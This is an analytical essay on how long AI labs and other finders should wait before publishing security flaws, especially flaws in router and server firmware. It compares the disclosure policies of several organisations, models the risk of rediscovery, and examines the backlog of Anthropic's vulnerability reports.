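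The best schedule for this flaw would probably have been to publish an advisory about 30 days after the first report that included a tested patch. That advisory would have given the workarounds but left out the details of the attack. The labs did wait until more than 30 days after the actual advisory to publish their own technical accounts, and by then HPE had fixed firmware for many of its servers. If the wait had been counted from TianoCore's merge, it would have ended on 14 November, one day after the last of those HPE builds, and most other vendors' customers would have gained little from it.

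### Routers and controllers are harder cases

Most home routers don't use EDK II, so CVE-2026-97631 is largely a problem for servers and PCs. Some factories and water plants run their control software on ordinary PCs and servers, so they need to check those machines. Embedded devices more often start with other open-source programs, such as U-Boot and Barebox. Microsoft found flaws in both with the help of its AI assistant, Security Copilot, which it says saved its team about a week of work. So AI can help review shared boot code for embedded devices too, and a flaw in U-Boot could spread through as many brands as one in EDK II.

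The supply chains for servers and routers also work in much the same way. AMD sends server owners to their hardware maker, just as a router's chip maker would send router owners to the brand. A cheap router is at least as likely as a server to contain a component that no one maintains. If the volunteer behind Larkfield's web server gave up the project, a lab would have to find someone else to accept its patch before Larkfield or any other router maker could build on it.

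But servers have several advantages. EDK II's source code is public, so Anthropic's model could write a fix for the actual code. When a router's firmware is closed, a lab can often find a flaw but can't supply a patch that the vendor can merge. Companies such as HPE have staff who prepare firmware for many models, and their customers employ administrators who can read an advisory and schedule an update. A family with a Larkfield R2 has neither such a vendor nor an administrator, and a plant may need its vendor's approval before it can change a controller.

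The attack on EDK II also works only while a machine boots from the network, which many servers rarely do, whereas a router's administration page is available all day. If the Larkfield flaw had leaked in the same way, attackers could have used it at any time against any R2 whose network they could reach. The lack of known attacks on EDK II is therefore very weak evidence that a lab could safely publish a router flaw before the fixed firmware is ready.

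The case for early publication also depends on how easily users can work around the flaw. Most server owners can switch off network booting without losing anything they use. Larkfield's customers could protect themselves that quickly only if the router let them switch off its administration page, and many would need that page to install the fix.

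## How long should a lab wait before it publishes?

The CVE Program and the ISO standards leave the disclosure deadline to the finder, who must weigh two risks. While the flaw is secret, someone else may find it and attack devices whose owners have had no warning. After publication, any attacker can learn of it, and some affected devices may still have no fix. Finders have commonly waited 90 days. In November 2026, Project Zero and Anthropic announced within three days of each other that they would move to 30 days for serious flaws, and both gave AI as the reason.

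Anthropic explained its decision in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026). CERT/CC announced a 45-day wait in 2000 and keeps it in its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*. OpenAI's September 2025 policy has no deadline.

| Organisation | Deadline, counted from the report | If attackers are already using the flaw | Grounds for more time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days | Sooner, with no set number of days | Changes to a standard or to core parts of an operating system |
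| Project Zero (Silvanovich) | 90 days; 60 from 2 February 2027; 30 from 3 January 2028 | Google's separate policy for such cases applies | Rare exceptions |
| Anthropic, from 1 January 2027 | 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws, 45 for others | 7 days, plus 7 if the maintainer is working on a fix | 14 days on request if the vendor is making progress; longer for exceptionally complex fixes |
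| OpenAI | None | May publish without the vendor's consent | None needed |

Anthropic's deadlines apply only to findings that a person has reviewed. They exclude, for example, the raw findings of OSS Scanner, a free service that scans open-source projects for maintainers who sign up.

Anthropic gives vendors less time for more serious flaws. It also generally accepts the maintainer's severity rating, so a vendor that rates a flaw "medium" gets 15 more days. Silvanovich rejects severity as a basis for deadlines because it affects how much damage an attacker can do, not how likely an attacker is to find the flaw. She is probably right, because a severe flaw makes attacks more damaging both during the embargo and after publication, so severity alone favours neither a short wait nor a long one.

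CERT/CC considers 45 days "a pretty tough deadline" for a large organisation and doubts that a shorter one would help. But it won't wait indefinitely, because people who discover a flaw often publish it themselves to force the vendor to act. Its timetable could conflict with Anthropic's. Suppose a router maker ignores a report of a serious flaw, and Anthropic brings in CERT/CC on day 15. If CERT/CC counts 45 days from then, it will publish on day 60, a month after Anthropic's deadline. In such a case, Anthropic should accept CERT/CC's date.

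### Exceptions wide enough for most firmware

Anthropic accepts that 30 or 45 days is too short for some flaws, including those in "hard-to-deploy software, such as critical infrastructure", and those that require a change to a technical specification. In these cases it will agree on a timeline with the vendor.

A pump controller at a water plant clearly qualifies for the exception. A Larkfield router isn't critical infrastructure, but its update is hard to deploy if each household has to install it by hand. A vendor can't tell from the policy whether Anthropic will apply the exception to nearly all firmware except in devices that update themselves, or only to firmware in places like water plants and power stations, which would leave out most routers and cameras.

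Project Zero is less flexible. Silvanovich advises hardware vendors to prepare for a serious flaw to be published suddenly, including by planning measures other than a patch, because attackers may find it first. From January 2028, a router maker should therefore expect to have 30 days before publication.

CERT/CC's written exceptions to its 45-day deadline wouldn't cover an ordinary bug in a router's administration page, but in practice it often waits longer. It published the Tenda password 48 days after contacting Tenda, the RDK-B flaws after 65 days, the dnsmasq flaws after 90 and the PixieFail flaws 166 days after AMI received notice. These four cases aren't a random sample, but only the Tenda disclosure came close to the deadline, and Tenda hadn't answered.

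This kind of flexibility is reasonable for a coordinator that negotiates each case, but less suitable for a lab that sends hundreds of reports, because the lab would have to negotiate most of its firmware deadlines one by one. CERT/CC itself advises finders and vendors to declare their policies in advance to avoid surprises. A lab that knows most firmware fixes will miss its general deadline should publish a separate deadline for firmware.

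### How likely is rediscovery?

The main argument for shorter deadlines is rediscovery. Anthropic argues that a 90-day deadline made sense when a flaw would probably stay private for months, but that if one model can find a flaw, another is now increasingly likely to find it too. It reports seeing more rediscovery but gives no figure.

A simple model shows how much the rate matters. Assume that a flaw which is still secret has the same chance of rediscovery every day. The chance that someone else finds it within T years is then

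P = 1 − exp(−λT)

where λ is the rate of rediscovery per year. If a share r of secret flaws is rediscovered within a year, λ = −ln(1 − r). For r = 5.7%, λ is about 0.059, and an embargo of 90 days (T = 90/365) gives P = 1.4%.

| Share rediscovered within a year | 30 days | 45 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% (RAND's 2017 estimate) | 0.5% | 0.7% | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| 20% (top of a rival 2017 estimate) | 1.8% | 2.7% | 3.6% | 5.4% |
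| 50% (illustration) | 5.5% | 8.2% | 10.8% | 15.7% |
| 90% (illustration) | 17.2% | 24.7% | 31.5% | 43.3% |

Cutting the deadline from 90 days to 30 avoids about one rediscovery per hundred flaws at RAND's rate, and about ten if the rate is 50% a year.

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study from the American research institute RAND, examined more than 200 exploits that a group of professional exploit developers had collected between 2002 and 2016. All were for zero-day vulnerabilities, meaning flaws with no released fix. After a year, outsiders had found and disclosed about 5.7% of the vulnerabilities in a given stockpile. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* puts the chance of this happening to a vulnerability in the first 90 days at under 1%.

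Other figures from the same study suggest a higher rate. Ablon and Bogart estimate that about a quarter of exploits stay secret for no more than a year and a half, which would mean about 17% a year at a constant rate. The data also cover only rediscoveries that became public, so they leave out any attacker who found one of these flaws and used it quietly.

*Measuring Vulnerability Rediscovery* (Schneier on Security, 2017) gives a rival estimate that 15% to 20% of vulnerabilities are found independently at least twice within a year. For Android, the share was 13.9% within 60 days, 20% within 90 and just over 21% within 120. If the remaining flaws had continued to be rediscovered at the rate of the first 60 days, the share would have reached 26% by day 120. Rediscovery may have slowed because many of the flaws had been fixed by then. A yearly average can therefore understate the risk in the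 first weeks, when the choice of deadline matters most.

Both estimates predate AI agents, and no comparable rate exists for the flaws that agents find. The evidence so far is a handful of cases, including a critical flaw in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites. According to *PHP2Shell* (Moussouris, 2026), the security company Calif reported the flaw on 11 August. Wiz reported it 13 days later, on 24 August, and OpenAI reported it 38 days after Calif, on 18 September, although Calif was working under an OpenAI programme.

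Someone who hears about a flaw can find it much faster. After a researcher mentioned that a PHP bug was coming, a team at the software company Chainguard used a frontier model to find the same flaws that night. Madhavapeddy (2026) describes a similar experience with an open-source web library in *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*. Attackers were probing his server for the flaw minutes after he posted the fix, and his own agents could find the exploit from only a rough description. The model's assumption of a constant discovery rate therefore doesn't hold once a rumour spreads, and a vague early warning to device owners may help attackers nearly as much as a full advisory.

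Cases like PHP become known because several people found the same flaw, so they can't show how often that happens. PHP is also among the most closely examined software. Even when the same model scanned Caliptra's firmware repeatedly, one scan often missed flaws that another found. The rate of rediscovery for an obscure camera may still be low.

More people are looking for vulnerabilities, though. *SoK*, a NIST-led survey (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), found that CVE records credited 10,326 different finders from January to October 2026, compared with 3,987 a year earlier. People with no previous credit received 70% of the credits. The increase in finders should raise the rate of rediscovery, mostly in popular software and in components that many products share.

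A lab can roughly estimate the risk that attackers will find a particular flaw. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, part of a debate on the oss-security mailing list, Dahlman (2026) distinguished between a flaw that a small model finds on a home computer and one that costs Anthropic tens of thousands of dollars to find. After confirming a flaw, the lab could run a cheap public model on the same firmware several times. If the model keeps finding the flaw, the lab should assume that attackers can find it too.

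### Publishing before the firmware is ready

The formula does not account for devices that are still vulnerable when the finder publishes. If the vendor has not released new firmware by then, every affected device is still vulnerable.

Suppose Larkfield needs 75 days to produce new firmware, and half of all secret flaws are rediscovered within a year. If the researcher waits for the firmware, there is a 13% chance that someone else finds the flaw first. On average, an outsider knows of the flaw for 5.1 days before the firmware is ready (T − P/λ, where T is the 75-day wait, P is the 13% chance and λ is the daily rate of rediscovery). If she publishes on day 30 instead, the average is 0.8 days before publication plus all 45 days after it, so the routers are exposed for about 46 days, nine times as long.

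A 30-day deadline can still be better if it makes Larkfield work faster. The last column shows when the firmware would have to be ready if the 30-day deadline is to do as well as waiting until day 75.

| Share rediscovered within a year | Average exposure if the finder waits 75 days | Firmware needed by about |
|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | 0.5 days | Day 30 |
| 50% | 5.1 days | Day 34 |
| 90% | 15.2 days | Day 43 |

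So even if nine in ten secret flaws were rediscovered within a year, Larkfield would have to finish more than a month early.

Two assumptions in the calculation favour early publication. It counts every rediscovery as an attacker's, although many are by other researchers, and it treats one outsider knowing about a flaw as equal to everyone knowing. But it also leaves out the fact that owners have no reason to defend themselves while a flaw is secret, and this omission favours waiting. The calculation excludes the patch gap after release because it would add about the same exposure either way.

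Publication also lets owners use a workaround. In the 50% case, publishing on day 30 would match the longer wait only if about nine in ten owners applied the workaround at once. That response was plausible for the EDK II flaw, but not for a home router whose owner has never heard of the advisory.

### Do deadlines make vendors faster?

The case for a 30-day firmware deadline therefore depends heavily on whether vendors respond to it. In *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, Arora, Telang and Xu (2008) built an economic model in which a planner acting for society sets the period before publication and a vendor decides when to release its patch. Customers bear much of the harm from a late patch, so the vendor tends to release it later than is best for society. The planner can shorten the period to make the vendor release the patch sooner.

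This explains why a deadline can help, but not how short it should be for a router maker. Some evidence comes from the Zero Day Initiative, which gives vendors 120 days. In a sample of 1,417 of its advisories, Lbath and colleagues found that the median time from report to fix was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. So vendors seem to use most of the time they're given, and some could probably work faster.

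But the sample includes only flaws that vendors fixed, and it covers many kinds of software. In the latest quarter the median rose to 148 days, the highest in the series. That figure comes from only 28 cases over six weeks, so the rise may be chance, but it is also consistent with vendors having more reports than they could handle.

Google is a well-resourced vendor, and it can update its Chrome browser without help from a chip maker or contract manufacturer. Lbath and colleagues found that Chrome's median time to fix an outside report fell from 50 days in 2020–2023 to between 36 and 45 days in 2026. The median was 16 to 26 days when the report named an AI system as the finder, but many of those fixes would still miss a 30-day deadline.

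Pressure can get a vendor to deal with a report sooner, but it can't shorten testing much. For the data-centre network cards, testing alone took well over 30 days. PHP's maintainers, who had to correct every supported version, released their fix 71 days after the first report. A 30-day deadline would have passed on 10 September, after the second report but almost six weeks before the fix.

According to Silvanovich, vendors warned Project Zero of three risks in moving too fast. Publishing unfixed flaws could harm users while vendors were still improving their processes. Vendors might prioritize Project Zero's reports over more serious flaws reported by others. And a vendor that saw no chance of meeting the deadline might stop trying.

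The second warning applies especially to small firmware makers. If Larkfield has three engineers and a lab's deadline expires next week, they will probably work on the flaw the lab reported even if a customer has reported a worse one. Two labs with 30-day deadlines could take up all their time. A lab should let a vendor postpone fixing a flaw it reported to deal with a worse one, whoever found it.

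Project Zero responded by phasing in its deadlines over nearly 14 months. Anthropic gave vendors 46 days' notice of its change. Anthropic also promises to include a patch or workaround where possible and to agree on a pace before sending many reports to one project. These commitments should help open-source maintainers more than makers of closed router firmware, who can rarely use a lab's patch.

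### What the 2026 records show

If AI had already made embargoes unsafe, public records should contain signs of it. Lbath and colleagues counted 89,749 CVE records from January to October 2026, more than double the 39,638 in the same months of 2025. The share rated critical or high rose from 46% in 2025 to 56% in July to October 2026. Less than 3% of all the records name an AI system as the finder, but most records don't name the tool used.

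The time from disclosure to attack has barely changed. The survey looked at flaws that CISA added to its list of exploited vulnerabilities within 90 days of their CVE record. The median gap was two to five days in every year from 2022 to 2026. Public exploit code appeared a median of five days after the CVE record in 2026, slightly later than in earlier years.

If attackers were rediscovering more flaws during embargoes, the share of CISA-listed flaws that were listed on or before the day their record appeared should be rising. It has been between 24% and 30% every year, with no trend. This is some evidence against a sharp rise in rediscovery by attackers. But it covers only records published up to mid-July 2026 and only attacks that someone noticed, and home routers rarely have anything that would detect an attack.

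Lbath and colleagues offer two explanations. Defenders may have handled more flaws at the same pace, or attackers may not yet be using AI widely or may be using it in ways the records don't capture. If attackers are just slow to adopt AI, past data will understate the risk of a 90-day embargo in 2027.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. According to Greig's *Google* (2026), attackers exploited 141 of the flaws Google tracked between January and August 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, which is about two thirds more per month. Monthly disclosures roughly doubled over the same eight months, from 5,045 to 10,740.

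The two sets of results are compatible, because attackers can exploit more flaws without exploiting each one sooner. Google attributes the increase mainly to rapid attacks on high-risk flaws rather than to a surge in new zero-days. It suggests that attackers may be using AI to study patches and advisories. In one case, an AI agent from Hacktron AI found a flaw in BeyondTrust software. One group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of disclosure, and five more groups were doing so by the seventh day.

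Labs have reason to be cautious about publishing firmware flaws before a fix exists, because attackers seem to do much of their work after a flaw becomes public, and a router stays exposed until it gets new firmware. About 14% of the exploited flaws were in edge and security appliances, the devices that connect a network to the internet or protect it. Google also names the router maker TOTOLINK among the few vendors that account for many of the year's disclosures.

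The survey also found that outside maintainers had fixed 5% to 26% of the reports sent in bulk, compared with 58% to 94% of those from programmes that selected their reports. The programmes differ in too many ways to show that bulk reporting causes the gap. Still, a lab that sends reports in bulk with a 30-day deadline should expect many deadlines to pass without a fix.

### Should flaws found by AI have an embargo at all?

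Some open-source maintainers favor much faster disclosure than Anthropic does. In an April 2026 post that Dahlman quotes, Jeremy Stanley wrote that he was "sorely tempted" to treat any flaw found with a language model as trivial for others to find, and to stop working under embargo. He also feared that AI services might train on what maintainers typed while preparing a secret fix, and so reveal it to other users. According to Lbath and colleagues, Linux maintainers now ask that flaws found with a language model be treated as public.

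The maintainers of the data-transfer program curl now want reports of low- and medium-severity flaws sent to their public bug tracker, and keep private reporting for the rest. Bressers (2026), in *Dear Open Source Developers*, supports the change because secrecy makes volunteers' work harder. While a flaw is secret, they can't use their public code repository or automatic tests, or ask other contributors to review the fix. They also have to remember who knows about which flaw, often for several flaws at once. Bressers admits that his predictions about public reporting are speculation.

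Complaints about embargoes predate AI bug-finding. Red Hat's *The hidden costs of embargoes* (2015) argued that security work should become more open, like the rest of open-source development. The company's recent posts put more weight on coordination. Fox (2026), in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse*, argues that AI's speed can't replace a process that depends on people and trust. An article with the same title in Spanish, MuyLinux's *La comunicación responsable en la era del “Vulnpocalypse”* (2026), explains that people validate findings, judge their real impact, develop reliable fixes and advise operators on how to protect themselves.

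Red Hat points to two cases from 2026 in which coordination failed. The researchers who found the Linux flaw Copy Fail told the kernel's developers but not the companies that ship Linux systems. Somebody leaked details of another flaw, Dirty Frag, so the researcher had to disclose it before anyone could develop patches. Router makers are in the same position as those Linux companies, but they usually need longer to prepare an update.

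Embargoes also give defenders time to prepare. Space Rogue, a security veteran at the code-scanning company Semgrep, describes in *Your Embargo-Breaking Blog Post Isn’t Security Research. It’s Marketing Bullshit* (2026) how his colleagues used a day's notice of a serious flaw to add protections to their product and write to customers. Another company then published about six hours early, before the vendor had released its patch.

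Dahlman makes the best practical objection to Stanley's proposal. Finding flaws has become easier much faster than fixing them has, so ending embargoes would turn more reports into emergencies without reducing the work. Emergencies interrupt maintainers and slow their other fixes. He also doubts that leaks through AI training are the main concern, since the lists in question allow embargoes of at most 14 days, far less than it takes to train a new model.

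But an embargo gets harder to keep as more people find the same flaw, because every new finder becomes another party to it, as Moussouris notes. Participants may also disagree about when it should end. Chainguard received the PHP patch in confidence and released it more than six hours before the agreed time because its chief executive believed attacks had begun. The PHP Foundation called this a unilateral break of the embargo and said it had found no working public exploit. A lab with a 7-day rule for exploited flaws will face the same dispute, so it should tell vendors in advance what evidence of exploitation it will accept.

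The maintainers' case is strongest for software that users can update the same day. It is weaker for firmware, because a public fix to a component can come months before the device makers' own fixes. Yet a secret fix helps only the vendors that hear about it, and few embargoes include every router maker that uses a component. Curl's rule is a sensible compromise, because a head start on minor flaws isn't worth the volunteers' time, but a few weeks of private work with the largest device makers on serious flaws can still protect many people.

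### A separate deadline for firmware

A lab could reasonably give a firmware vendor up to 90 days if the vendor confirms the flaw, lists the models it is checking and names a release date. Ninety days allows more time for testing than Anthropic's 30 days plus a 14-day extension, but it would still be too short for many of the vendors in the Zero Day Initiative's sample, so it would keep some pressure on them. The lab should publish earlier if the patched firmware is ready, or if a workaround would protect nearly every owner.

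If a vendor doesn't reply, the lab should publish 45 days after the coordinator first tried to reach it, rather than wait the longer period. That would match CERT/CC's practice and still leave time to find other affected brands. For a flaw that attackers are already using, Anthropic's seven days is a sensible target for a workaround, though hardly any firmware vendor could build and test a proper fix in that time.

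Fixes for some industrial controllers will take more than 90 days, but the lab should set a new date each time it grants an extension and record the reason. Otherwise vendors will learn to treat the deadline as negotiable. The lab should also shorten the wait if a cheap public model repeatedly finds the flaw, because owners may then need a warning more than the vendor needs secrecy.

These numbers should change as evidence on rediscovery improves, and the labs are well placed to supply it. When a vendor replies that it already has a report of the same flaw, the lab can ask how far apart the two reports were. If Anthropic, Google and OpenAI published those intervals, with firmware counted separately, finders could base deadlines on measured rates instead of guesses.

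## What changes when one finder reports thousands of flaws?

A disclosure deadline is fair only if the vendor can start on the flaw soon after learning of it. Larkfield can do that when a researcher sends it one report. An AI lab could send it more reports in a day than its engineers can handle in months, so most of the deadlines would pass before they started on the flaws.

Labs and their partners already find flaws by the thousand. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's update of 22 May, reports that about 50 partners with early access to the company's model Claude Mythos Preview had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their own software after one month. Cloudflare, which runs a large network for delivering websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Outsiders can't check the total because, as Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) points out, partners such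 as Microsoft and Cisco can fix flaws in their own products without announcing them.

Anthropic's reports to other people's projects are easier to track. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects and knew of fixes for 629. It doesn't count firmware flaws separately, but some devices run code from these projects. Its published findings include 13 CVE records for wolfSSL, an encryption library used in billions of devices, and two for dnsmasq, a program used in many home routers.

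### What Anthropic counts

Dividing 629 by 5,087 gives a fix rate of 12%, but that figure means little without the definitions in Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) and on the dashboard itself.

| Count on 2 November 2026 | Number | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | Every distinct crash or suspected flaw that a Claude model produced, before anyone checked it |
| Reviewed | 6,376 | Candidates that an outside security company checked |
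| Confirmed | 6,009 | Reviewed candidates that the company judged real, including known flaws and ones the maintainer is unlikely to fix |
| Reported after review | 1,862 | Confirmed flaws sent to the maintainer |
| Reported directly | 3,225 | Findings sent without that outside check, possibly including false positives |
| Acknowledged | 3,635 | Reports that the maintainer has responded to |
| Patched upstream | 629 | Reported flaws for which the maintainer has since released a fix |
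| Advisories | 733 | 230 CVE records and 503 notices on the code-hosting site GitHub; one flaw can have both |

The 12% probably understates how well maintainers are doing. Some reports were only days old, and false positives among the direct reports will never need a fix. Anthropic also misses some fixes that maintainers release without an advisory. But for devices the figure overstates progress, because "patched upstream" refers to the open-source project, not to the firmware built on it.

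The security company VulnCheck was much harsher in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), which compared 37,966 "reported findings" with 217 fixes. But the 37,966 are candidates, most of which Anthropic has not reported to anyone. The 217 come from a separate public ledger, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026). VulnCheck also counted only 15 new fixes since September, while Anthropic's own total rose to 629 from the 421 that VulnCheck quoted that month.

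But VulnCheck is right about the direction. Over roughly the same period, Anthropic's models flagged nearly 12,000 more suspected flaws, which is more than 50 times as fast as maintainers released fixes. The share of reports that maintainers had acknowledged fell from 91% in May to 71% in November. Newer reports have had less time to get a reply, but Anthropic attributes the count partly to the number of reports maintainers now receive.

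### Where findings wait

Suppose one of Anthropic's models flags the overflow in the web server inside the Larkfield R2. The finding goes on the list of candidates. One of six outside security companies reproduces it and rates its severity, someone checks whether a fix already exists, and the volunteer who maintains the web server gets a written report. He decides whether he agrees, ranks it against his other work, writes a fix and releases a new version. Larkfield then has to build and test firmware for each device model.

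The first queue is the longest, with about 28,000 candidates that had neither been reviewed by an outside company nor sent directly to a maintainer by 2 November. The outside companies had reviewed 5,008 candidates by 26 August and 6,376 by 2 November, which is about 140 a week between those dates. At that pace they would need almost four years to clear the queue, even if the models found nothing more. Many of the candidates may be trivial or false. Anthropic can shorten the queue by sending more findings directly to maintainers, but then the maintainers have to check them.

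Reports of confirmed flaws are also delayed. In May, Anthropic had yet to report 827 confirmed flaws of high or critical severity. Many confirmed flaws are still unreported, which Anthropic attributes to a lack of capacity.

Maintainers then have their own queues, and some asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. High- and critical-severity flaws took two weeks to patch on average, but that figure covers only patched flaws, so it leaves out the slowest cases. Companies that fix their own code can move faster. Business customers of Anthropic's scanning tool patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

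Large vendors have different problems. At the CVE Program forum in July 2026, Deana O'Meara of the chip maker NVIDIA said it was hard to find the right engineering team for each report when there are so many. Ken Williams of Broadcom, which makes chips and software, said companies may find a flaw internally and then receive outside reports of it months later. Respondents to the forum's survey said the main bottleneck was triage, which means deciding which reports are real and urgent. Some had seen reports increase tenfold or more, and many described burnout. The respondents had chosen to attend an event about AI and vulnerabilities, so the survey may overstate the problem across the industry.

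### Two hundred reports at once

Suppose a lab sends Larkfield 200 valid reports on one day, and Larkfield can fix 5 flaws a week. By a deadline D days later, Larkfield will have fixed 5 × D/7 of them. It needs 40 weeks, or 280 days, to fix all 200.

| Deadline | Fixed in time | Published without a fix | Average further wait for a fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 21 | 179 | 125 days |
| 45 days | 32 | 168 | 118 days |
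| 90 days | 64 | 136 | 95 days |

Extending the deadline from 30 days to 90 would let Larkfield fix only 43 more of the 200 flaws before they are published. To fix all 200 in time, it would have to fix 47 a week under the 30-day deadline or 16 a week under the 90-day one. A small company can't hire and train enough firmware engineers for either rate before the embargo ends.

The table also counts a flaw as fixed once an engineer has corrected the code. If Larkfield releases firmware only once a quarter, owners may have received none of the 21 corrections by day 30.

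But Larkfield can put many fixes in one release without repeating every test for each fix. Microsoft's monthly update in July 2026 addressed 622 vulnerabilities, according to SANS (2026), a security training organisation. Few router makers have anything like Microsoft's staff or test equipment, but a vendor that gets many reports at once should still plan a few large releases rather than handle each flaw separately. The lab should set its publication dates to match those releases.

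### What pacing costs

Under its pacing rule, Anthropic tries to agree on a sustainable rate with a maintainer before sending many findings, unless attackers are already using the flaws. If the lab sent Larkfield 5 reports a week, Larkfield could fix each batch before the next arrived, so no deadline would pass without a fix.

Larkfield would still need 40 weeks and would fix the last flaw on the same day as before, but that flaw would have spent most of the time in the lab's queue instead of Larkfield's. The disclosure period starts only when the lab reports a flaw, so a lab can meet every deadline in its policy while holding some flaws for most of a year.

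Someone else may find the flaws during that time. If half of all secret flaws are rediscovered within a year, then under the constant-rate model used earlier for disclosure deadlines, outsiders would find about 45 of the 200 before Larkfield fixed them. At RAND's 2017 estimate of 5.7% a year, they would find about 4, and at 90%, about 106. In June, VulnCheck asked how many of Anthropic's waiting findings attackers would discover and exploit first. In September, it identified 18 published findings that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. Those cases did no harm, but they show that other people also find flaws that are waiting in the queue.

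Pacing the reports is still better than sending all 200 with a 30-day deadline. Even at the 90% rate, 106 flaws that at least one outsider knows about are probably less dangerous than 179 that every attacker can read about. This comparison ignores owners who would apply a workaround after publication, but few households would work through 179 advisories.

The lab can reduce the drawbacks of pacing by telling Larkfield at the start how many flaws are waiting, which products they affect, and how severe they seem. Larkfield could then ask for the most severe flaws first, hire help, or decide to replace the web server instead of repairing it 60 times. The lab should also exempt more flaws from pacing than Anthropic does. If a flaw lets an attacker take over a device from the internet without a password, the lab should tell the vendor at once, however long the vendor's queue is.

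### Review, labels, duplicates and ranking

Human review protects vendors from false reports, but it also limits how many reports Anthropic can send. The outside companies judged 94.2% of the candidates they reviewed to be real flaws, but agreed less often with the models' severity ratings. By May, reviewers had examined 1,752 candidates that Mythos Preview rated high or critical, and had confirmed 1,587 as real flaws but only 1,094 as high or critical.

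According to Anthropic's policy, a human researcher has generally reviewed and confirmed the flaws it reports. Yet 3,225 of its reports so far (63%) went directly to maintainers without the outside check. Some maintainers asked for unchecked findings, and a well-staffed project may prefer to get them early. Anthropic should publish how many of these direct reports went to projects that had asked for them, because otherwise outsiders can't tell how often it follows its general rule.

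Unreviewed findings can be much less reliable. According to VulnCheck, curl's maintainers decided that 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's OSS Scanner did not describe vulnerabilities. This is a small sample from one project, and a rejected report can still describe a real bug that isn't a security flaw, but the maintainers had to read all 34 reports.

Anthropic also labels reports that began with an AI system. A vendor can use the label to send them to a separate queue, as some forum participants already do. But the vendor may then leave that queue until last, including the reports that a human has carefully confirmed. Good writing is no longer a useful sign that a report is correct. Madison Ficorilli of GitHub told a conference in August that flawed AI reports can be so convincing that it may be easier to fix the supposed vulnerability than to disprove it, according to Cybersecurity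 Dive (2026). The label should therefore also record who checked the finding and whether the attack worked on a real device, in an emulator or not at all.

Merging duplicates saves the vendor work, but a lab can fail to recognise its own duplicates. In November, Anthropic lowered three of its published totals after discovering that many of its reported findings duplicated others it had found. VulnCheck counted about 1,654 duplicates in the ledger. In firmware, one mistake can produce an alert for every model that contains it, so 200 alerts might need only 60 corrections. But merging too eagerly can lose real flaws, as happened in the TOTOLINK test. The lab should group related findings in one report and list each location, so the vendor can check that its fix covers them all.

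Ranking helps most when time is short. If 20 of Larkfield's 200 flaws are critical and it fixes those first, it finishes them in 28 days. The rank should depend on both severity and exposure, meaning whether an attacker can reach the flaw on devices as people use them. The CVE Program asks labs in its pilot to assess exposure. Models are poor at giving a severity score directly, but Erick Galinkin of NVIDIA told the forum that they may do better if they score each component separately.

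A low rank can be wrong, though, because attackers can combine several weaknesses, as Saeed Abbasi of the security company Qualys pointed out. Two minor flaws in a router might together give full control. Ranking also takes time. Chris Nims of the bank Capital One said that engineers can spend longer arguing about whether a flaw is exploitable than fixing it would take. That is less often true of firmware, where testing can take weeks, but engineers still have good reason not to argue over a one-line correction that can go into the next release.

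### The lab's store of unpublished flaws

A lab that finds flaws faster than it can report them builds up a store of unreported flaws that would be valuable to a thief. Anthropic's full record of a finding has fields for the flaw's location, the technical details and the steps to reproduce it, and it identifies the proof-of-concept file. Someone who copied thousands of these records would avoid most of the work of finding the flaws. The vendors couldn't warn anyone, because they wouldn't yet know the flaws existed.

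This argument is based on what the store contains, not on a known theft. The store may also be worth less than its size suggests, because no human has checked most of the candidate flaws and some would be useless to an attacker. But an intelligence service with its own models could sort them, and would need only a few that work on widely used routers.

The lab could shrink its collection by deleting the details and searching again when the vendor is ready, but it might not find the same flaws twice, as the repeated Caliptra scans showed. A better precaution is to store working exploits separately from the descriptions, give each outside reviewer access only to their own cases, and delete exploits once nobody needs them to test a fix. The lab can also stop scanning a vendor's products when that vendor's queue is full. It would then miss flaws that attackers might find, but it could do little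 about them until the vendor caught up.

Anthropic's ledger gives outsiders a limited way to check how long the company holds a flaw. For each entry, Anthropic publishes a hash, a short code that is computed from the full record but doesn't reveal the flaw. If Anthropic later publishes the record, anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that the record hasn't changed.

However, the ledger covers few of the findings that Anthropic has yet to report. It had 7,349 entries on 2 November. Subtracting the 5,087 disclosed findings and the duplicates and withdrawals that VulnCheck counted leaves fewer than 200 entries for unreported findings. The ledger's dates also come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the hash appeared. A stronger rule would be to publish a hash as soon as a reviewer confirms a flaw, and a monthly count of confirmed flaws grouped by how long they have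 waited to be reported.

### Reports past their deadline

Volume can make a lab miss its own deadlines too. On 16 November, Anthropic announced that it had not published some high- and critical-severity flaws by its 90-day deadline. It gave the maintainers another 30 days, after which it will publish the reports on its dashboard. The maintainers will have had at least 120 days by then, compared with the 30 days Anthropic will allow for new reports of the same severity from January.

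Anthropic did not say how many reports were overdue or why. The number could be large, because Anthropic had sent 1,596 reports of all severities by 22 May and in November knew of only 629 fixes. Even if all of those fixes were for reports sent by 22 May, more than 900 of those reports had no known fix, though some may have been false, duplicated or withdrawn.

The extra 30 days are reasonable, because maintainers who had seen the deadline pass without consequence needed a warning before Anthropic began to enforce it. But if Anthropic publishes all the reports together, device makers will have to assess flaws in many components at once. Anthropic should use the 30 days to notify makers of affected devices and then spread publication over several weeks, starting with flaws that already have a fix or a workaround. In future, it should publish the number of overdue reports each month, so that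 vendors know whether it is enforcing the deadline.

### Can the CVE system keep up?

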